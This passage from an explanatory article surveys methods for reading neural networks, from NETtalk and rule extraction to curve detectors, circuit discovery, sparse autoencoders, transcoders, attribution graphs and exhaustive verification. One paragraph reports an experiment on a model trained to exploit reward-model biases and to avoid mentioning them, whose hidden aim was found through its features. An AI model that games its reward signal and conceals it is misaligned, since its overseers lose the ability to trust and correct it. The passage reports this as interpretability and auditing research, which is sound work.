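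Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different weights, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match the units of one with those of another. Someone who had labelled all 80 units of one network would have had to start again with the next. The clustering gave almost the same tree each time, however, so the finding about groups of units carried over. Random changes of up to 0.5 to every weight made little difference to NETtalk's accuracy, and no single unit was essential, so even a correct description of one unit explained very little of what the network did.

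In 1988 Paul Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to tell a metal cylinder from a similarly shaped rock by their sonar echoes, each described by 60 numbers. The best networks classified about 90% of new echoes correctly. For close analysis, Gorman and Sejnowski chose a network with only three hidden units and about 190 weights and biases. Even for this network, they needed clustering to sort the patterns of weighted input that reached each unit. The units responded to features such as the bandwidth of an echo and how it began and died away.

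These were all small networks, two of them with a single hidden layer, and reading them still took effort. An article in The Conversation quotes David Rumelhart on even earlier models, which he and Jay McClelland built in the late 1970s: "we just didn't understand them." His recollection is evidence that a network can be hard to understand without being deep, although the article attributes the decline in explainability to the growing number of layers.

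### Translating weights into rules

In the 1990s, many researchers instead used programs to translate trained networks into if-then rules, which the researchers then read.

Some of these programs worked unit by unit. Suppose a unit has ten inputs that are each 0 or 1, all its weights are 1 and its bias is −4.5. It is on when at least five inputs are 1. A program that lists every sufficient combination of five inputs will print C(10, 5) = 252 rules. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that uses rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions", so this unit needs only one. Trained weights are rarely equal, so their method groups similar weights, replaces each with its group's average, drops the groups that cannot affect the result and retrains the biases to compensate. They used it on networks that had been built from rules written by experts, which helped a great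 deal because the hidden units already had names.

Names matter even more when there are several layers. A network might have ten hidden units like the one above, each with its own ten inputs, and an output unit that is on when at least five hidden units are on. Eleven short rules describe this network. But if the hidden units have no names that a reader understands, the rules must refer to the 100 inputs directly. There are 252 ways to choose five hidden units and 252 ways to switch on each of the five, which makes 252⁶ rules, or about 256 trillion.

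Trepan, a 1996 program by Mark Craven and Shavlik, does not use the hidden units. It runs the network on many inputs and grows a decision tree that imitates the network's answers, so the procedure is the same however many layers the network has. But the tree is a second model. Although it usually agrees with the network, it will mislead a reader wherever the two differ, and closer agreement tends to require a bigger tree.

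### Ten curve detectors and 26 attention heads

Later networks were too large to read in full, so researchers studied small parts of them thoroughly. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues began publishing a series of articles on InceptionV1, another name for the 22-layer GoogLeNet. One of these, *Curve Detectors*, describes ten units in a layer of 480. Each unit responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

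Cammarata and his co-authors generated images that excited each curve detector as much as possible, sorted the photographs that excited it, and rotated drawn curves to see at which angles its response rose and fell. They also read its weights from the layer below, where units detect short pieces of line and curve. A curve detector has positive weights from pieces that would lie along its own arc and negative weights from pieces that bend the wrong way. In a follow-up article in 2021, they used only this explanation to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained ones. Few explanations of hidden units have been put to such a demanding test.

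InceptionV1 has about 5,800 units, counting each filter as one unit and leaving out the small filters that only compress the signal. The ten curve detectors are 0.2% of them. Another article in the series sorted all 1,056 units of the first five layers, or 18% of the total, into families, but it examined most of them much less closely and left some as miscellaneous.

The best-known case in a language model concerns one point of grammar. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Ro Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, and the model ranked the correct name higher in over 99% of their examples. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel in the same sublayer.

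Wang and his co-authors found a circuit of 26 heads, a small part of the model that carries out this behaviour. Some heads in the early and middle blocks detect that John has appeared twice. Four heads in the eighth and ninth blocks carry this information to the last word and steer later heads away from John. Heads in the tenth and eleventh blocks then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

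To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The model's preference for Mary over John, measured as a difference in scores, fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit accounted for 87% of it. That is an impressive figure, but it applies to one kind of sentence. The test doesn't show what the circuit's 26 heads, 18% of the model's 144, do in other sentences. The feed-forward sublayers, with 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden units, kept running during the test, and the explanation covers almost nothing of what they do.

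| Network | Depth | Parts | Parts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | 3 hidden layers | 30 hidden units | 4 |
| NETtalk | 1 hidden layer | 80 hidden units | A few, plus the grouping of sounds |
| Sonar | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden units | 3, in outline |
| InceptionV1 | 22 layers | About 5,800 units | 10 in detail, 1,056 in outline |
| GPT-2 small | 12 blocks | 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward units | 26 heads, for one task |

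Since the deeper networks here are also much larger, the table cannot show which of the two limited the readers.

### The time needed to read every unit

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to look at a unit's weights and strongest examples and write down what it does. NETtalk's 80 hidden units would take 800 minutes, or about two working days. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward units (48 blocks of 6,400), which would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million (126 blocks of 53,248), which would take 1.1 million hours, or about 560 working years.

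Each total is the network's depth times its width. Llama has 22 times as many feed-forward units as GPT-2 XL because it has 2.6 times as many blocks and each block has 8.3 times as many units. With GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks, Llama would still take about 210 years to read. If all 6.7 million of its units were in a single hidden layer, reading them would take the same 560 years.

A team of 560 people could do the 560 working years of reading in one year, for much less than it costs to train a leading model. The more serious problem is that ten minutes is too little time to study a unit carefully. Cammarata and his colleagues wrote two long articles about ten units. At a month per unit, which is not unreasonable for that standard of evidence, one person would need more than half a million years to study Llama's units. Ten minutes is enough for a label such as "responds to dates", and programs can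 now write such labels. A list of 6.7 million labels would still not explain how the units work together.

### What depth adds to the work

Depth matters once the reader moves from single units to the connections between them. In NETtalk, every connection has a labelled end because it either starts at a letter or finishes at a feature of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained a version with two hidden layers of 80 units each, in which 6,400 connections (80 × 80) run between hidden units and have no label at either end.

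The number of routes through the network grows faster still. In the one-layer NETtalk there are 203 × 80 × 26 = 422,240 routes from an input through a hidden unit to an output. Eighty more hidden units can go in the same layer or in a new one:

| Hidden units | Minutes to read every unit | Routes from input to output |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 80 | 800 | 422,240 |
| One layer of 160 | 1,600 | 844,480 |
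| Two layers of 80 | 1,600 | 33,779,200 |

The two larger networks each have 160 hidden units, so they take equally long to read unit by unit, but the deeper one has 40 times as many routes. Depth causes this difference, since the deeper network has fewer connections.

The path count for ResNets also applies to transformers, so L sublayers give 2ᴸ paths. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers and about 17 million paths, GPT-2 XL has 96 sublayers and about 8 × 10²⁸ paths, and Llama 3.1 405B has 252 sublayers and about 7 × 10⁷⁵ paths. Adding one sublayer doubles the count, but widening the sublayers doesn't change it unless paths through different heads are counted separately. In that case, each attention sublayer of GPT-2 small offers 13 options (one of 12 heads, or none), and the number of paths rises from 17 million to almost 10¹⁷.

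A researcher doesn't need to read all of these paths. Short paths account for most of the effect in the residual networks where researchers have measured this, and the explanation of the Mary and John sentences needs only a few kinds of path. Residual connections also make some reading easier, because a researcher can apply the logit lens to the output of a single unit, even in the third block, and see which words it makes more likely. A plain network has no such shortcut. The result is provisional because later blocks can use the unit's output for something else.

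Later layers can also hide what earlier ones do. When Wang and his co-authors disabled the heads that copy Mary's name, other heads that normally contributed little did part of the copying instead. Judging a head only by the effect of removing it would therefore have underestimated the heads that mattered most. Heads in the same block compute at the same time and cannot compensate for one another in this way, so the compensation has to come from a later layer.

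### Units with several meanings

Even one unit can be hard to label. Olah and his colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. No short description covers all three, and a response to a new photograph could mean any of them.

This also happens in shallow networks. The unit sits well up in a 22-layer network, but NETtalk has only one hidden layer, and most of its 80 hidden units also took part in several regularities. A likely explanation is that networks have more features to represent than they have units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that very small networks share units between features when the features rarely occur together.

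One example network has five features and a hidden layer of two numbers. It has to compress the five values into two and then recover all five. If it used each hidden number for a single feature, it would lose the other three. Training can instead arrange the five features as arrows in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart.

To recover a feature, the network measures how far the hidden point lies along that feature's arrow. Suppose one feature is on, with a value of 1, and every arrow has length 1. The measurement is then 1 for that feature's arrow, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU reduces the correct measurement to 0.69 and sets the other four to 0. Slightly longer arrows bring the 0.69 back up to 1. The method fails when several features are on at once, because their arrows add up to a point that could also represent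 a different set of features, so it is worth using only if features are seldom on together.

Someone who reads the two hidden numbers one at a time will find both muddled, although the network as a whole is orderly. If the first arrow points along the horizontal axis, the first hidden number responds to all five features and the second to four. The numbers mix features because the layer is too narrow, and adding layers of the same width would not fix this. The toy model may not capture everything that happens in a large network, but it shows that a unit can have several meanings without any depth. It also fits Sejnowski and Rosenberg's 1987 conclusion that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units.

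### Large linear models

A linear model, the opposite of a deep network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the common view that such models are always easier to understand. He suggests that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. People will disagree about what is reasonable, but only by a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a big enough linear model, rule list or decision tree is less transparent than a compact neural network.

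Only seven of NETtalk's 203 inputs are on at a time, so to work through one letter by hand, a person has to add 7 × 80 weights and then do 80 × 26 multiplications, or 2,640 steps. At five seconds a step, this takes 3 hours and 40 minutes. A linear model has no hidden layers, but one with a million non-zero inputs needs a million multiplications, which would take about eight months of full-time work at the same pace.

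Lipton also points out that a model's size can differ greatly from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each case follows only one route. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro show the same gap on a larger scale, because they use only some of their experts for each token. Adding experts therefore mainly makes it harder to understand the whole model, rather than to follow one prediction.

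Another kind of transparency requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Linear models can fail this requirement too. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network that works on raw ones, so their weights may apply to quantities that mean little to a reader.

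Size alone can make a model too hard to read, but the first hidden layer already removes a shortcut that linear models offer. In a linear model, raising one input by 1 always changes the output by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. Someone who wants to know how one input matters in a linear model with a million weights can look up that input's weight and ignore the other 999,999. In the XOR network, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1, so no single number describes the effect of x₁.

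### Features built in stages

Some people would argue that layers instead make a network easier to read, because they divide a hard problem into simple steps. The curve detectors support this view. Describing one directly in terms of pixels would mean covering thin and thick curves, light and dark ones, and lines of any colour. In terms of the layer below, it is a set of short pieces arranged along an arc. The eleven rules that replaced 256 trillion also support this view.

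Reading a network by hand works as long as a person can name what each intermediate unit detects. Olah and his colleagues followed one chain in InceptionV1 where units for windows and wheels feed a unit for cars. The weights match the layout of a car, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But in the next layer they found no pure car unit. The network had spread its information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. The reader can no longer follow the chain there because the units have several meanings. This can happen at any depth, but a deep network has more places where it can.

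If a reader has a 90% chance of interpreting each step correctly, and mistakes at different steps are independent, a three-step explanation has a 73% chance of being right, a five-step explanation 59%, and a 20-step explanation 12%. The explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses Mary has about three main steps, spread over 12 blocks. Whether a 126-block model is harder to read in this respect depends on how many steps its calculations take, which can be far fewer than the number of blocks.

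## Inspecting large networks with the help of other programs

A program can label the units of a large network much faster than a person can. Other programs break a network's activity into parts with clearer meanings, or find which parts produce a given behaviour. All of these methods still require some human work, and only part of that work grows with depth.

### Labels for every unit of GPT-2 XL

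In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 feed-forward units of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the first step, in which a language model receives some text with the unit's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to. One explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the unit's activations on text, and a program scored how well the predictions matched the real values.

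The score is essentially a correlation. Suppose a unit's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 miss the weak response to the last word, but their correlation with the real values is still 0.97. If the explanation is too broad, GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0, which would lower the correlation to 0.53.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that a little over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained units were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the low scores were partly due to GPT-4's weaker explanations. But any short label would score poorly for a unit that responds to both cat faces and fronts of cars.

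The method worked less well on larger models, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. If so, greater depth would make networks harder to inspect. Larger models are also wider, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Even a perfect score doesn't show what a unit is for. A unit labelled "active at full stops" could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could help count sentences. A researcher has to study the later layers to find out which.

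The explanations scored higher when a more capable model wrote them, and today's language models write much better than the GPT-4 of 2023. But even a better writer can't find a single meaning in a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore largely moved from labelling individual units to labelling features, which other networks extract from the activity of many units at once.

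### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to copy the activity of a larger network. Its input x is a list of numbers from one place in that network, such as the running total after a certain block. It computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Df + c

where f lists the strengths of the features and x̂ is the copy. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

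‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises features for being on. Each column of D has length 1, because training could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns.

The toy network with five features, arranged as arrows in a plane, shows why the penalty helps. Suppose a sparse autoencoder receives the network's two hidden numbers and has five hidden units, one per arrow. When only the first feature is on, the two numbers are (1, 0). The autoencoder can copy them by setting its first unit to 1. It can instead set the units for the two neighbouring arrows to 1.618 each, because the vertical parts of those arrows cancel and the horizontal parts add up to 1. Both copies are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and about 3.24λ for the second. Training therefore favours the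 copy that uses the single correct feature.

The penalty also makes the copy slightly wrong. If the first unit has strength s, the total loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the strength is 0.95, and 5% of the signal is missing. A smaller λ gives a better copy but allows more features to be active at once, which makes each harder to interpret. Some later designs avoid this error by capping the number of active features instead.

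A sparse autoencoder can fail to capture a substantial part of a large model's activity. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activity, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Someone still has to name the features, usually by reading texts on which they are strongly active. A language model can draft the names, but a feature may have no simple name, because the objective rewards sparse reconstructions whether or not the features are meaningful.

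### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a network. To explain how features at one place produce features at another, a researcher has to trace their effects through the feed-forward sublayer in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature is typically a combination of very many units, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing every unit produces an enormous circuit.

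*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses a transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce the feed-forward sublayer's output from the sublayer's input. The transcoder thus replaces a sublayer that has many active units with a wider one that has few.

This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Suppose feature i in an early block adds the vector dᵢ to the running total whenever its strength is 1, and feature j in a later block multiplies the running total by the vector eⱼ. Leaving aside normalisation, the direct effect of i on j is

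fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The product of the two vectors depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. Only the strength fᵢ changes from one input to the next.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders, and their features were at least about as easy to interpret. But a transcoder only approximates the part of the network it replaces, so a circuit of transcoder features may differ from what the original units do.

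### Searching for circuits with ACDC

Wang and his co-authors disabled many parts of GPT-2 small and measured the effects to find the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC that automates this search.

A person first chooses a behaviour and writes prompts that produce it. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. The person also writes corrupted prompts, which are similar but don't favour the same answers, and decides how finely to divide the model. ACDC then works as follows:

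1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the output of every part.
2. It runs the model on the normal prompts, but replaces what passes along one connection into the final output with the stored value.
3. It measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently.
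4. It repeats this for the other connections, working backwards from the output to the input.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This is strong evidence that a program can do much of the searching.

ACDC's recovery of known circuits is weaker evidence that it would work on new behaviours. Its results depended heavily on the threshold, the measure of success and the corrupted prompts. On two tiny networks with known algorithms, it did badly with corrupted prompts but found the circuits perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to show which settings work. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand may be incomplete.

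ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour. Some heads in the Mary and John circuit lower the score of the correct name. Removing them improves the model's performance on the task, so a search that only preserves good performance can discard them. Using the KL divergence should help, because it measures any change in the predictions, but even with it ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

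Backup heads, like those in the Mary and John circuit, cause another difficulty. When two heads can do the same job, ACDC may delete whichever it tests first, and it then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit would not show that the model had a spare. The order of deletion affected the result in one of the experiments.

The program's output is a diagram of connections. A person still has to work out what each part computes and test that account.

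### A search program that learns from earlier searches

ACDC starts its search from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single program to search GPT-2 small. A faster method first picks 3,000 promising connections. The program then removes up to 30 of them at a time, or all the connections leaving one component. It gains reward as the circuit shrinks and loses reward if the circuit no longer reproduces the model's predictions closely enough.

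Khadka trained the program on twelve behaviours (four variants of each of three tasks) and tested it on seven others. Earlier research had named components for six of those seven, and the program recovered most or all of these components, including 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. The program had therefore learned something about searching that carried over to new behaviours.

Its circuits were usually larger than ACDC's, however:

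| Behaviour | Connections kept by ACDC | Connections kept by MechRL | Model runs for ACDC | Model runs for MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,123 | 11,918 | 2,528 |
| Later year | 84 | 464 | 4,383 | 2,529 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 390 | 4,155 | 2,422 |

The first two behaviours were in MechRL's training set and the third was not. Training took about 600,000 model runs. Across ten behaviours, ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs per behaviour and MechRL about 2,500, so MechRL's savings would offset its training after roughly 100 behaviours. But MechRL's figures for new behaviours, including the pronoun result, exclude a short round of extra training that takes about 40,000 runs each time. With those runs included, MechRL uses more computation than ACDC on each new behaviour, so it never offsets its training. Khadka claims no saving in total computation and presents the work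 as evidence that a program can learn to search.

All these experiments used GPT-2 small. Even in this small model, Khadka left out one well-known behaviour, continuing repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate connections.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model from Anthropic. At ten minutes each, reading all the features would take about 2,500 working years, over four times as long as reading the feed-forward units of Llama 3.1 405B. The method is practical only because few features are active on any one prompt.

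Lindsey and his co-authors used a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, Lindsey's team runs the original model and keeps its attention weights fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original sublayer's, they add the difference back as an error node, an uninterpreted part of the computation.

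A program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the predicted token, and removes the minor contributions, leaving an attribution graph. A person labels its features from example texts, groups related ones and traces the main paths through the graph. The researchers test the resulting explanation by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model.

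One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as direct connections from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not by itself explain the new answer, so the test is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

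The method also showed that the model prepares for later words. The model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". Lindsey and his co-authors found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

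Another experiment used a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The training also discouraged the model from mentioning those biases. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, but in only one when the same text appeared without the dialogue format. After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about having written it. Suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. An inspector would want to discover a hidden aim like this one, although here the researchers already knew about it.

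These examples are successes, but most attempts go less well. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human work. At three hours per prompt, and if failures take as long as successes, each useful explanation takes about 12 hours.

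The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights. They can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that word.

More researchers can now do this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for open models, and Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate the labelling and grouping, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on a 2-billion-parameter model. The work people do by hand is therefore still the hardest part of the method to scale.

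*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) examines how a model's representations are organised. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many separate processes can use. If large models have one that holds what they can put into words, it would be a natural place to start inspecting them, though computation that bypasses it would still require other methods.

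### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation can pass the same tests. For example, one reader of the hand-built XOR network might say that the hidden unit h₁ is above zero when at least one input is on, h₂ is above zero when both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". Another might say that h₁ equals 1 exactly when XOR is true, so it already contains the answer and h₂ only corrects the format. Both accounts fit all four inputs.

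Changing the network's activity can help decide between them. With both inputs on, setting h₂ to zero raises the output from 0 to 2. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that h₂ only changes the format.

More than one explanation can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR. Its 18 connections can form at most 262,144 smaller networks, few enough for a computer to check them all. Many of these computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the researchers could interpret the units of a single one as different sets of logical operations.

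They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. An algorithm counted as a match only if changing one of its steps had the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activity. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places, so even a network with six hidden units can have incompatible explanations that pass strict tests.

How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. As Méloux and colleagues recognise, any explanation that works on the tested inputs can be used to predict or control the network on those inputs. Relying on it for other inputs is risky, because two explanations that work equally well on the tested inputs may disagree on others.

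The examples used to define a behaviour can also change the circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters and, by Sun's count, more than 79,000 connections. Sun used numbers of one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths, then ranked every connection by importance for each combination and compared the rankings.

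The combinations fell into about five groups, including sums with numbers of equal length and sums with a longer first number. No two combinations had the same ranking. Swapping the longer and shorter number could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which fits the idea that it handles the two cases differently. An explanation based only on two-digit sums might therefore be wrong about longer ones. But some connections mattered for every combination, so the model did not use an entirely separate circuit for each length.

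Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, put a limit on how much the choice of examples can affect the result. Their program leaves out each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit finder on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It accepts a part of the network if the finder chooses it in reliably more than a share τ of the samples, rejects it if the finder leaves it out equally often, and otherwise makes no decision. Every accepted or rejected part then keeps its status, with 99.9% confidence, under any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

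r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image networks, the settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but each sample then contains about 1% of the examples, which works only if the original set is large.

When GPT-2 small had to choose between the names Mary and John, the certified circuit kept 13% of the connections and the ordinary circuit kept 30%. Both always gave the right name. In ResNet-101, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and recognised 95% of ImageNet pictures in the classes they represented. The ordinary circuits kept 70% and recognised 83%.

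The full ResNet scored only 78%, lower than the circuits taken from it. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The higher scores alone therefore don't show that the smaller circuits represent their classes better.

Anani and colleagues' program finds stable circuits in only about 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary search takes, because it reuses calculations. But if the underlying circuit finder always misses the same head, the certified circuit will leave it out too.

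### What extra layers cost

The number of possible connections grows with depth, because each part of a transformer can affect every later part through the running total. In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs (two set its attention weights and the third supplies the information it moves), and each feed-forward sublayer counts as one part. This gives 32,491 connections. The same count for other arrangements of its 144 heads is:

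| Blocks | Heads per block | Possible connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 723 |
| 2 | 72 | 16,566 |
| 6 | 24 | 28,108 |
| 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| 24 | 6 | 37,477 |

Going from one block to two multiplies the number of connections by 23, but going from 12 to 24 adds only 15%. Keeping 12 blocks and doubling the heads in each would give 121,915 connections, almost four times as many as before. Once a model has a few blocks, a search like ACDC takes a lot of computation mainly because the model has many heads, whether they come from depth or width.

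Depth increases the size of a cross-layer transcoder more directly, because each feature needs a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on an 18-layer model. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, each needs 9.5 output vectors on average. In a 126-layer model, each would need an average of 63.5, even if the total number of features were the same.

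Errors can also build up across layers. If transcoders replaced every feed-forward sublayer without correction, a mistake in an early layer would change the input to all later ones. Error nodes prevent this by restoring the original output at each layer, but they leave gaps in the explanation. If a fifth of the influence on every feature came from error nodes, following the graph back three steps would account for 51% of the influence on the output, and ten steps would account for only 11%. The loss, like mistakes in reading by hand, depends on the number of steps in the calculation, not the number of blocks.

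Cross-layer transcoders can also make a deep calculation look shallow. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose circuit is known. Suppose one layer computes A and the next uses A to compute B. A faithful copy needs one feature for A and another for B. But a feature in the first layer can write directly to the second layer's output, which may reproduce B without a second feature. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training can result in the false shortcut. There is preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models.

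This makes the direct connections from Dallas to Austin harder to interpret, since they could be real shortcuts or products of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues note that their method makes long-range connections more prominent and can suggest indirect effects that the original model doesn't have. Experiments on the original model, like swapping Texas for California, are therefore more convincing than the graph alone. An ordinary transcoder for each layer cannot skip ahead in this way, but it may repeat the same feature in several layers.

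Other parts of the work have little to do with depth. A wider layer has room for more features to label, and ACDC needs a new search for each behaviour. Each attribution graph explains one predicted token, so fully explaining a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 graphs. If each graph takes three hours to read, that is 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Halving the number of blocks in the model might make each graph simpler, but it would not reduce the number of graphs.

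## Checking every case: how many cases there are and how hard the problem is

Exhaustive checking must cover every case, which can mean every possible input or, in a ReLU network, every possible activation pattern. For the same network, the number of inputs can be tiny and the number of patterns enormous, or the reverse.

### Every possible input

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. That makes 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine running at 10¹⁸ images a second for ten billion years would check about 3 × 10³⁵ of them.

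The number of layers does not appear in this calculation because it affects only the time needed per image. A network with 100 layers takes about ten times as much work as one with 10 layers of the same width. Removing one pixel from the image would save far more work, because it would divide the number of cases by 256. Language models have the same problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

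A computer can test a network on every input value in a range if the input is small enough. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small ReLU networks, each with one input and two to five layers (counting the output layer), to follow a curve. They ran each network on every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3, about 2.15 billion values, to find its largest error. With a second input over the same range, there would have been almost 5 × 10¹⁸ cases.

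Trying every input also catches rounding errors, which a proof based on exact arithmetic can miss. For example, the function x/(1 + |x|) rises as x increases, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Every activation pattern

A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can therefore quickly check whether any input with a given pattern breaks a requirement. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so checking infinitely many inputs reduces to checking a finite number of cases.

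In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. The units are in six hidden layers, but this upper limit would be the same if they were all in one layer or each in its own layer.

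Most of these patterns can never occur, but depth affects how many can. According to the formulas for linear regions, with five inputs, a single layer of 300 units has at most about 20 billion regions, while six layers of 50 units can have at least 10³¹. However, Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary training produces networks with far fewer regions than these maximums.

The table compares the two counts for four networks:

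| Network | Possible inputs | Activation patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, with binary inputs | 4 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu, with 32-bit inputs | About 10⁴⁸ | About 10⁹⁰ |
| MNIST, three layers of 32 units | About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | About 10²⁹ |
| Addition modulo 59, 512 hidden units | 3,481 | About 10¹⁵⁴ |

Someone checking a network can go through either its inputs or its patterns, whichever are fewer. The MNIST network has fewer patterns, and the addition network has fewer inputs.

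### Adding modulo 113

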